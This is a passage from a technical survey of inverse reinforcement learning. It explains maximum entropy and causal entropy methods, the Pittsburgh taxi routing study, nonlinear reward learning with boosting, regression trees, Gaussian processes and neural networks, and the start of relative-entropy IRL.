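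In tests on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The tests favoured the Bayesian method, though, because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal demonstrator and the demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

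The main drawback of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the amount of computation it requires. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had so far demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete decision processes. Maximum entropy methods, which return a single reward, had scaled to much larger problems.

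### From matched features to a distribution over paths

Feature matching guarantees the demonstrator's return under any linear reward, but many distributions over paths match the same features. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals with one trip that circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges, while every other trip avoids interstates and bridges.

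Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the highest-entropy distribution over paths ζ that matches the demonstrated feature averages. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), is zero if one path has all the probability and greatest if every path is equally likely. Maximising it spreads the interstate miles over many trips and adds no preference that matching the features does not require.

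Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path and f̃ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and η for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, since θ·f(ζ) is the path's total linear reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each additional unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times more probable.

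To find θ, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ),

the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's. If the model uses too little interstate, the weight on interstate miles rises. The function has no local maxima to get stuck in, and its gradient is zero exactly when the features match.

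In the two-route example, let θ be the weight on delay, so that θ = −w. The driver's average delay is 0.2, and the model's is the probability of the slow route, e^θ/(1 + e^θ). At θ = 0 the model's average is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the weight falls. It stops falling when e^θ/(1 + e^θ) = 0.2, which gives e^θ = 0.25 and θ = ln 0.25, or about −1.39. The Bayesian method with a flat prior gives the same most probable weight. The weight measures the driver's dislike of delay relative to the randomness in the driver's choices. At this weight, a route with two units of delay would be 1/16 as probable as the fast one.

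If the driver had taken the fast route all 10 times, no finite weight would match, and θ would fall without limit. Ziebart and colleagues point to a standard remedy of penalising large weights and requiring the features to match only approximately. The penalty acts much like a prior, and for such a consistent driver it would determine the estimate of θ.

### Counting paths without listing them

The gradient requires the model's expected feature totals, and there are usually too many paths to list. With 20 successive junctions and two roads out of each, there are over a million paths but only 40 roads. Ziebart and colleagues calculate the totals by working with roads, in two passes:

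1. In the backward pass, start from the destination and work out, for each junction, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from there to the destination. Each junction's sum comes from those of the junctions one road further on.
2. In the forward pass, start from the origin and work out the same sum over all paths from there to each junction.
3. For each road, multiply the forward sum at its start, exp(reward) for the road itself, and the backward sum at its end. Dividing by the sum over all complete paths gives the expected number of times that the model uses the road.

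The totals for the gradient come from multiplying each road's expected use by its features and adding the results. In practice, the two passes that form the method's inner loop run for a limited number of steps, so they leave out very long paths.

### Choosing a path or choosing each turn

The Bayesian likelihood assigns probabilities to single actions, whereas maximum entropy assigns them to whole paths, so the two can give the same path different probabilities even if the reward is the same. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 leaves A by its own road, while paths 1 and 2 share a road at first and then split. An action-level model gives each road out of A a probability of 50%, because the two are equally good, and then splits the shared road's 50% equally between paths 1 and 2. Path 3 therefore has a probability of 50%, and paths 1 and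 2 have 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third.

The action-level shares depend on where the roads branch, and they can change for the return trip from B to A. In a larger network, the best route may not be the most probable one, because it passes more junctions and some probability goes to other routes at each. A learner that fits such a model to real trips may adjust the weights to compensate for the shape of the network.

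Equal shares aren't always right either. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a car park they pass, most drivers would treat them as one route. A 50/25/25 split, with 25% for each of these two paths, would then be closer to drivers' actual choices. In the path model, listing a trivial variant as a separate path raises the route's combined probability.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the objective on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 deterministic transitions between them. The records yielded about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403.

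The reward was linear in 22 features, which counted miles separately by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, and counted turns by kind. Because no feature referred to a particular street, one set of weights could serve every destination, and the learner could predict routes through parts of the city that no driver in the training set had visited.

For each test trip, the models received the origin and destination and predicted the route. The results were as follows.

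| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest estimated travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level model, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and the researchers report that its advantages were statistically significant at the 1% level, but the gaps were small. It matched 6.4 percentage points more trips than maximum margin planning, or about 475 of the 7,403, and 2.2 points more than the best action-level result, or about 165. It led the action-level model by one point in average distance. The trips came from only 25 drivers, so they weren't fully independent. Restricting the maximum entropy learner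 to a fixed class of reasonably good paths may also have helped it.

The difference in log-probability is larger. A gap of 1.06 means the maximum entropy model made the recorded routes nearly three times as probable on average, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this was measured on training or test trips. Maximum margin planning has no entry because it produces a best path but no probabilities.

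Probabilities also make it possible to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which *Navigate Like a Cabbie* did using Bayes' theorem. After a tenth of the trip, the average error was 6.7 km, compared with 7.7 km for the best competing method.

The same paper also suggests that features may matter more than the objective. It added features for the time of day, accidents, congestion and closures, and one for each road segment. With these, maximum entropy achieved at least a 90% match on 61.0% of routes, against 44.0% for the shortest travel time. The 61.0% is 8 points higher than in the first study, a bigger improvement than switching from maximum margin to maximum entropy produced. The comparison is rough because the researchers trained on 80% of the trips this time instead of 20%.

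### When chance affects the outcome

Roads lead where the map shows, but many actions have random results. For these cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ζ)) × Π P(s′ | s,a).

They offered this as an approximation for problems in which chance has little effect on behaviour. When chance has a larger effect, the formula makes people appear risk-seeking.

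Suppose someone chooses between a sure reward of 1.2 and a lottery that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The lottery is worth 1 on average, so the sure reward is better. The path model gives the sure reward a weight of e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 and the lottery a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e² ≈ 4.19, so the lottery gets a probability of about 56% and the sure reward 44%. When the lottery is chosen, the model also gives it an 88% chance of paying 2, although the real chance is 50%.

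*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) showed that the formula exactly solves a slightly different problem. Among the distributions that match the features, it selects the one closest to the dynamics in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This gives the formula a proper derivation and also explains the 88%, because the closest distribution may shift the odds of chance events if the reward is high enough, which no real policy can do.

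They also found that the forward-backward algorithm published for this model only approximates its expected features, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that most public implementations had copied this algorithm. In the lottery example, the published forward pass combines the 56% with the real, even odds and gives an average reward of 1.09, whereas the average under the model's distribution is 1.51. An exact algorithm learned better rewards in their experiments.

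### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the flaw by separating the demonstrator's choices from chance. They hold the dynamics fixed and maximise only the randomness of the choices, given what the demonstrator knows when making them. With discounting, as Gleave and Toyer write it, the causal entropy of a policy π is

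H = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The feature constraint is the same as before, and so is the use of multipliers θ. For fixed θ, the policy must maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ ( θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ],

which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for unpredictable choices.

Consider one state in which each action a is worth Q(a), including whatever follows. The best probabilities maximise Σ π(a)(Q(a) − log π(a)), subject to summing to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that π(a) is proportional to exp Q(a), and substituting this back gives a total of log Σ exp Q(a). Working backwards through time, one state at a time, produces the soft Bellman equations:

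Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ).

The ordinary Bellman equations, which define optimal behaviour, use the maximum of Q(s,a) instead of the log-sum in the second line. The log-sum exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

The first equation averages V(s′) over next states without exponentiating it first, so the lottery is worth exactly 1 and its probability is e¹/(e¹ + e^1.2), or about 45%. The path model uses log Σ P(s′ | s,a) exp V(s′) instead, which gives extra weight to lucky outcomes. If each action has only one possible next state, the two expressions are equal, and so are the two models. Causal entropy therefore also gives each path equal probability in the three-path example, because having two options adds log 2 to the value of the point where paths 1 and 2 split.

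The error in the path model can badly distort the learned reward. Suppose a demonstrator faces the lottery many times and follows the causal model with a weight of 1 on money, averaging 1.11 per choice. The path model matches that average with a weight of about 0.02. At any substantial weight, it predicts that the lottery pays out far more often than it really does, which makes the average too high. The learner would therefore conclude that the demonstrator, who cares about money, is almost indifferent to it.

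Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, in which a shortcut gives a reward of 1 or −100 with equal probability and a longer path always gives a reward of 1. If the discount factor is small enough, the path model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

Learning with causal entropy updates the weights in the same way as the path model, but its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations. Kang proves that each sweep of these equations multiplies the error by at most γ, the same guarantee as in ordinary planning. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 could take almost 700 sweeps.

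Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all demonstrators whose average features match the data. Log-loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator actually does. This result is a good reason to use the policy for forecasting, but it does not show that the weights are the demonstrator's real ones.

In a simulated game of pursuit, three agents with different likes and dislikes moved around a four-by-four grid, and their moves often failed. Trained on five trajectories from each of six versions of the game, the causal model predicted the agents' next actions consistently better than a path model did. In a helicopter simulator, the researchers learned a cost function from five imperfect attempts at hovering. The best controller for that cost function performed at least as well as the demonstrations.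 The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the demonstrated features optimal. Both tests are small, but the pursuit game isolates the effect of how the models treat chance, and its result is what the lottery example would suggest.

### The same model in economics

Economists had been using an equivalent model since the 1980s. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the person receives r(s,a) plus a private shock for each action, and picks the action with the highest total, including expected future value. The shocks are redrawn at each decision, and the analyst never sees them. For someone choosing a route, a shock might be a parcel to collect on the slow road or a wish to see the river.

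Economists usually assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that action a has the highest total is then exp Q(a)/Σ exp Q(b), and if the shocks average zero, the expected value of the highest total is log Σ exp Q(b). These are the second and third soft Bellman equations. Kang proves that, for the same reward, dynamics and discount factor, the two models have the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

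The estimation methods are similar too. John Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm solves the Bellman equation for each guess at the parameters, then adjusts the guess to make the observed choices more probable. It has the same inner loop and computational demands as maximum causal entropy.

The choice of interpretation affects how a designer should use the learned reward. A car that always takes the fast route improves on the driver if the two slow trips were mistakes, but does worse if the driver had good private reasons for them. In the second case, with a weight of −1.39 on delay, the driver's average value per trip, including the shocks, is ln(1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.22, compared with 0 for always taking the fast route. That loss is equivalent to 0.16 units of delay per trip. Designers who plan with the learned reward and drop the randomness are assuming, usually without saying so, that the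 demonstrator made mistakes.

### How quickly the error falls

Under the classical bound for feature matching, halving the permitted loss takes four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a better rate for the maximum causal entropy objective, using a different measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the learned policy's. The excess divergence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, while the excess error in earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning fell in proportion to 1/√n. Reducing the excess tenfold therefore takes about 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100. The squared error in the weights also falls in proportion to 1/n.

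The proof assumes that the reward is linear in a fixed number of bounded features, tasks have a finite length, trajectories are independent and the entropy bonus is positive. The objective must also curve in every direction around the best weights, which means that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The rate applies only once n is large enough, and this threshold rises as the curvature falls. The demonstrations do not need to cover every state, and the demonstrator does not need to follow the model. If the demonstrator does not follow it, the learner approaches the best available fit.

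In the two-route example, the curvature is the product of the two route probabilities, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of the weight after n trips is roughly 1/√(0.16n), which is 0.79 after 10 trips and 0.25 after 100, close to the Bayesian figures of 0.9 and 0.25. Very consistent demonstrators show clearly which route they prefer, but their trips give a less precise estimate of how strong the preference is. For a driver who takes the fast route 99% of the time, the curvature is only 0.0099, and it would take about 1,600 trips to match the precision of the first driver's 100.

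If the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator follows the model, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are random, there is a gap between the rate Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved achievable and the limit they proved no method can beat. In that case, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions differs from matching features on a finite sample. It might use the data better, but its objective can have local optima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments, and they leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate.

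Behavioural cloning also achieves the 1/n rate when the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities is linear in a few known features, up to normalisation, so the rate alone is not a reason to learn a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down directly. For taxi routes, for example, 22 weights covered every destination in Pittsburgh, whereas a direct policy would need a rule for each junction and destination.

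## Rewards that are nonlinear in the features, 2006 to 2015

### A rule that no weighted sum can express

Suppose a driver goes fast unless police are near. Let "fast" be 1 at high speed and 0 at low speed, and let "police" be 1 when a police car is close and 0 otherwise. A linear reward in these two features is

R = w₁ × fast + w₂ × police.

On a road without police, driving fast earns w₁ more than driving slowly. Near police, both speeds earn an additional w₂, so driving fast still earns w₁ more. The reward can match the driver's rule only if w₁ is positive in one case and negative in the other, which is impossible for a single weight.

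A maximum entropy learner with these features would return a misleading answer. Suppose police are near half the time, whatever the driver does, and the driver goes fast 90% of the time without police and 10% of the time with them. The average of "fast" is then 0.5, which a weight of w₁ = 0 matches exactly. The learned reward would therefore imply that the driver does not care about speed, and more demonstrations would only make the estimate of zero more certain.

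The product of the two features solves the problem:

R = w₁ × fast + w₂ × police + w₃ × fast × police.

Driving fast now earns w₁ more without police and w₁ + w₃ more near them. Under the softmax rule, the driver's choices give w₁ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and w₃ ≈ −4.4. This reward is still linear, but in three features instead of two, so whether a reward is linear depends on the chosen features.

A designer who thinks of the product can add it by hand, but there are far too many combinations to add them all this way. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim used 31 yes-or-no features for a simulated highway with police cars. A combination can include each feature, include its negation or omit it, which allows about 600 trillion combinations. The methods published between 2006 and 2015 mostly built combinations automatically from a basic set of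 features. In later work, people have taught features to robots, and language models have written features.

### Adding features by boosting

Maximum margin planning adjusts its weights until the planner's path resembles the teacher's. If the features are too crude, the two paths stay different whatever the weights are. Bagnell and colleagues used the remaining difference to construct a new feature. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, works with costs, which are negative rewards:

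1. Fit the weights to the current features and plan a path on each map, with the usual loss added.
2. Label every cell on the planned path +1, because its cost should rise, and every cell on the teacher's path −1.
3. Train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict these labels from the basic features.
4. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, add its output as a new feature and return to step 1.

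In the police example, the planner speeds past police cars, but the teacher does not. A tree that splits first on "fast" and then on "police" can isolate the combination and lower its reward.

This is gradient descent on the cost function. The objective to minimize is the cost of the teacher's path minus the cost of the planned one, so adding one unit to the cost of a cell raises the objective by one if the cell is on the teacher's path and lowers it by one if the cell is on the planned path. Following this gradient exactly would change the cost only at the feature values on those paths, which would help little on a new map. The classifier approximates the gradient and also covers the feature values in between.

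In one test, a teacher drew paths on an overhead image, and the only features were the grey level of each pixel, five blurred versions of it and a constant. The linear method learned an almost uniform cost map, so its planner went nearly straight to the goal. MMPBoost, using trees with 10 leaves, followed the teacher's routes well on a new area. The first feature it built mostly detected roads. MMPBoost also did better than the linear method did when given extra hand-designed features.

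In a second test, an operator drove a large robot off-road by remote control for several kilometres, which gave 301 short examples. After a few rounds of boosting, the learned costs reproduced the operator's paths better than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. Bagnell and colleagues report no separate test set for this comparison, so some of the advantage may come from fitting those examples.

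Planners such as A* need positive costs. To guarantee them, MMPBoost runs the whole linear algorithm inside each round, which makes it slow and awkward to implement. In 2009, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, replaced it with a simpler method called LEARCH, which adds each correction h to the logarithm of the cost:

log c ← log c + αh,

where α is a step size. The cost is then always positive, and because each correction multiplies it, costs can cover a much wider range. Even when h was linear in the features, LEARCH found good routes from blurred grey levels on which the linear method failed.

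A linear h still could not express the police rule. The cost would be exp(w₁ × fast + w₂ × police), so driving fast would multiply it by e^w₁ with or without police, and would either always raise the cost or always lower it. The rule needs a nonlinear h, such as a tree or a small neural network. Ratliff and colleagues suggest using linear corrections until they stop helping, then adding one nonlinear function as a new feature, whose weight later linear rounds can tune. This limits how nonlinear the final cost becomes.

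A more flexible cost function does not help with every imperfect demonstration. If a teacher crosses 12 cells of grass to go round an obstacle when 10 would do, no positive cost based on the features can give the longer path a lower total cost, because all the grass looks the same. The example contributes 12 labels of −1 and 10 of +1 for grass, so every round lowers the cost of grass, even if other examples show that grass should be expensive. Ratliff and colleagues correct for this by scaling down each path's labels according to the size of its visit counts, so that the two sets of labels cancel.

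### Building features with regression trees

MMPBoost keeps all the original features, including irrelevant ones. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, which starts from an empty set and builds only the features that seem necessary for the reward. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes FIRL as alternating between two steps.

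The first step solves a quadratic program to find a reward for each state. The rewards must make the demonstrations optimal while staying as close as possible, in squared error, to a weighted sum of the current features. The second step fits a regression tree that branches on the basic features to these rewards. Each leaf is a group of states, such as "fast, with police near", and membership of a leaf becomes a new feature. The algorithm keeps the smallest tree that represents the rewards well enough, then returns to the first step. Because the new features are logical combinations of the basic ones, Levine and colleagues could apply the learned reward to any environment where the basic features are defined.

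They compared the method with MMPBoost on a simulated highway. The results below are for a driver who speeds except near police. A speed of 1 is the speed of the surrounding traffic.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from demonstrator's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
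| MMPBoost | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Random policy | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

With maximum margin planning and standard MMPBoost, the car slowed to the speed of the traffic after a short distance. When MMPBoost started from a single relevant feature, the car kept its speed but frequently sped past police. The share of mispredicted actions barely reflects this failure, since it was only 0.6 percentage points higher than FIRL's.

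Levine and colleagues attribute the difference to irrelevant features. MMPBoost trains its classifiers only on the cells along two paths, and an irrelevant feature can easily separate one path from the other by chance. FIRL instead fits a reward over the whole state space. Levine and colleagues designed FIRL themselves, and they ran this comparison on a task with many irrelevant features. The image test that MMPBoost handled well had only seven inputs.

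### Gaussian process rewards

FIRL treats the demonstrator as optimal, so it has to explain mistakes as preferences. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a nonlinear reward with the maximum entropy likelihood, which allows for suboptimal choices. They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. A kernel gives the covariance between the rewards at two points x and x′ in feature space:

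k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)² ).

β sets how much rewards vary overall, and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. If λ for "police" is 0, the rewards for driving fast with and without police are perfectly correlated and must be equal. If λ is 4, their correlation is e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so they can differ considerably. The algorithm learns the λs from the demonstrations, and irrelevant features should end up with λs near zero.

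In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the analyst has noisy measurements of the function. No one measures the reward here, so the algorithm treats the rewards u at a limited set of "inducing points" as unknowns. It interpolates the rest,

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u,

where K_uu contains the covariances among the inducing points, and K_ru those between all the states and the inducing points. It then chooses u, β and the λs to maximise

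log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(β, λ),

leaving out a constant. The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrated actions. The second penalises rewards that the kernel makes improbable, such as very different values at two highly correlated points. The third favours simple kernels, in which few features matter.

The zero reward is a problem here too. As β or all the λs approach zero, the third term grows without limit, and if the rewards also shrink to zero, no other term offsets it. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a prior that penalises kernels under which one inducing point's reward almost determines another's. They also add a little noise to the points' positions.

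The algorithm inverts K_uu at every step of the optimisation, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. On a 32 by 32 grid, each inversion would take on the order of a billion operations with all 1,024 states as inducing points, but about two million with 128. Levine and colleagues used the states that the demonstrator visited, plus some random ones. The inner loop adds further computation.

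### Objectworld and the police highway

Levine and colleagues first tested the method on objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects placed at random. Cells within 3 steps of colour 1 have a negative reward, or a positive one if they are also within 2 steps of colour 2. All other cells have zero reward. As with police and speed, one feature reverses the effect of another. The learner received the distance to the nearest object of each colour, either as a number or as a set of yes-or-no thresholds, and most of the colours did not affect the reward. The agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time.

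With 16 or more example paths, each 8 steps long, the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen paths contain 128 steps, so the demonstrator visited at most an eighth of the grid. With 32 examples, the Gaussian process still performed well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Linear maximum entropy and FIRL both improved with more examples but still performed worse. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's random errors would have been optimal. The comparison favoured the Gaussian process in one respect, because the demonstrations came from the same maximum entropy model that it assumes.

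The second test was a three-lane highway on which the car could drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible, except within two car-lengths of a police vehicle, where it drove at no more than double the traffic's speed. The features were the car's speed and lane, and the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead and behind in each lane.

With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the other methods on the highway where it had learned, but much better when the experimenters applied the learned rewards to new random highways. The other methods had apparently learned rewards that relied on coincidences on the first highway. For example, if most of the police there ride motorcycles, a penalty for speeding near motorcycles would produce nearly the right behaviour on that highway and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.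 Testing only on the first highway would have understated the benefit of the nonlinear reward.

With numerical distances as features, the linear methods also performed poorly on the original road. The Gaussian process performed about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones, which is better evidence for its behavioural model than the objectworld results.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tasks because they are hard for linear rewards. They expect methods such as maximum entropy to perform about as well when good features are already known, but say this is often difficult to ensure in practice.

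### Passing the gradient through a neural network

The gradient in linear maximum entropy is the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split it into two factors. If the reward of a state with features f is g(f, θ), where θ stands for all the parameters of a neural network, the chain rule gives

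gradient = Σ over states (demonstrator's visits − model's expected visits) × ∂g/∂θ.

The first factor shows whether the reward of each state should rise or fall, and the second shows how each parameter affects that reward. If g is a weighted sum, ∂g/∂θ is the feature vector, and the formula reduces to the linear one.

Each training step calculates the reward of every state with the network, solves the soft Bellman equations, and computes how often the resulting policy visits each state. It then subtracts these visits from the demonstrator's and passes the differences back through the network, as in ordinary training. If the policy speeds past police five times and the demonstrator once, the signal for that state is −4, and it changes every parameter that contributed to the state's reward. The method still needs to know the dynamics and solve a full planning problem at every step. Once trained,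 though, the network takes the same time to calculate a reward no matter how many demonstrations it learned from, whereas a Gaussian process slows down as its number of inducing points grows.

On objectworld, where the demonstrators now took 30% of their actions at random, the Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations. The network needed more demonstrations to do as well, and it overfitted slightly more as the number of irrelevant colours increased.

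The network clearly outperformed the Gaussian process on a new test called binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue. The nine features of a cell are the colours of the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. This rule is close to a worst case for the kernel. With every λ equal to 1, two blocks that differ in one cell have a correlation of 0.61, even though changing that cell from red to blue can turn a positive reward into a negative one. Two blocks with four blue cells each have the same reward, but their correlation can be as low as 0.02 because they may differ in as many as eight cells. The Gaussian process therefore needed examples of most of the 512 possible blocks to assign the right rewards, whereas the network learned the rule accurately.

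But a designer who knew the rule could have supplied two features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", and the reward would have been linear in them.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced the ready-made spatial features with ones learned from the raw maps by the first layers of a larger network. This required more demonstrations, and performance approached that of the original features. They argue that the need for more data will not matter for robots that collect it themselves. That seems optimistic, because although a robot can record its surroundings on its own, someone still has to demonstrate the task.

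### Local optima, overfitting and inspection

The linear maximum entropy objective has a single peak, but the objective for even a very small network can have more than one. Suppose we write the weight w on delay in the two-route example as a product of two parameters, a × b. The best value of w is 1.39, so a = b = 1.18 and a = b = −1.18 are equally good. Halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the reward is zero and the fit is worse, so the objective has more than one peak. The gradient is also zero there, because a small change in a changes w only in proportion to b, and so a learner that started at that point would never leave it.

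Random starting values avoid that point but do not restore a general guarantee. The Gaussian process likelihood can also have several peaks when the kernel's parameters are unknown. For numerical features, Levine and colleagues used a kernel with a learned threshold for each feature, and needed several random restarts to find a good solution reliably. LEARCH's objective is convex in the cost function, but it loses this property when Ratliff and colleagues allow the teacher's path to be only approximately right. They report that the results were still satisfactory with more than a few examples.

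A more flexible reward also fits the demonstrations in more ways, which makes the original ambiguity worse. In the extreme case, every state has its own free reward, and the fitted rewards give almost no information about a new environment. The designer has to limit the flexibility, and each method does this differently: LEARCH stops boosting early, FIRL favors small trees, the Gaussian process relies on its kernel and priors, and the network penalizes large weights. These choices matter most where there are no demonstrations. For instance, the Gaussian process predicts a reward of zero far from all its inducing points, however much the driver would like or dislike being there. It could in principle also provide an uncertainty estimate for such places, which a cautious planner could use to avoid them, but Levine and colleagues left this for later work.

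A nonlinear reward is also harder to check by reading it. A person can look through 22 weights for a taxi driver and notice one with the wrong sign. From the λs of a Gaussian process, they can learn which features matter but not in which direction, and they can learn very little from the parameters of a network.

Choi and Kim wanted rewards that were both nonlinear and readable, so they extended Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a prior over logical combinations of features and sampled the combinations, their number and their weights together. On objectworld, their method found 4 features, while FIRL built 21. It performed about as well as the Gaussian process method with optimal demonstrations and better when 20% of the actions were random, but slightly worse on the police highway.

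Two of the four features were correct: "near colour 1 and near colour 2" and "near colour 1 but not near colour 2". The other two involved colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. The weights add up to a penalty of 18.8 for being near colour 1 but not colour 2 within 9 steps of colour 3, and 11.0 further away, when the two penalties should be equal. Anyone who reads the list can spot and remove this error, whereas people would probably notice the same mistake inside a neural network only when the car or robot behaved oddly near objects of colour 3.

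## Learning a reward without a model of the dynamics, 2011 to 2016

The neural network that solved binaryworld needed no hand-made features, but it still needed the exact probability of every move on the grid. No one has these probabilities for a ball swinging on a string or a plate scraping against a dish rack. Starting in 2011, researchers developed methods that use recorded trajectories instead.

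### Where the dynamics enter

Maximum entropy methods use the transition probabilities twice for every change to the reward, once to solve the soft Bellman equations and once to calculate how often the resulting policy visits each state. Margin methods use them to plan and to compute feature expectations. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) points out that most of these methods only need a subroutine that returns a good policy, and that reinforcement learning could find such a policy by trial and error. But the subroutine has to run again after every change to the reward, and each run takes many trials.

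A learner can have one of four kinds of access to the dynamics. If it has a known model, such as a road map or the rules of a board game, it can calculate the effects of any policy. If it learns a model from data, it counts how often each action led to each next state and plans as if these frequencies were correct, even for actions that the data barely cover. If it has a simulator or a live environment, it can try any policy and record what happens, even if no one could write down the transition probabilities. If it has only logged data, such as hospital records, it cannot try out policies.

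"Model-free" can refer to either of the last two situations, which are very different in practice. The best-known model-free methods from this period all need to sample from an environment. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) regard this sampling as an indirect use of knowledge about the dynamics.

### How the transition probabilities cancel

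Boularias and colleagues start with a baseline policy, for example one that picks actions at random. Let Q(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under this policy. They look for the distribution P that is closest to Q and approximately matches the demonstrator's average features f̃:

minimise Σ P(τ) ln( P(τ)/Q(τ) ), subject to |Σ P(τ)fᵢ(τ) − f̃ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each feature i.

The sum to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. The tolerances εᵢ allow for the error in averages taken over a few demonstrations. Attaching a multiplier θᵢ to each feature, as in maximum entropy, gives

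P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

The gradient for θᵢ is again the demonstrator's feature total minus the model's, Σ P(τ)fᵢ(τ), with a correction of size εᵢ that pulls the weight towards zero. The model's total is difficult to compute because the learner cannot draw trajectories from P.

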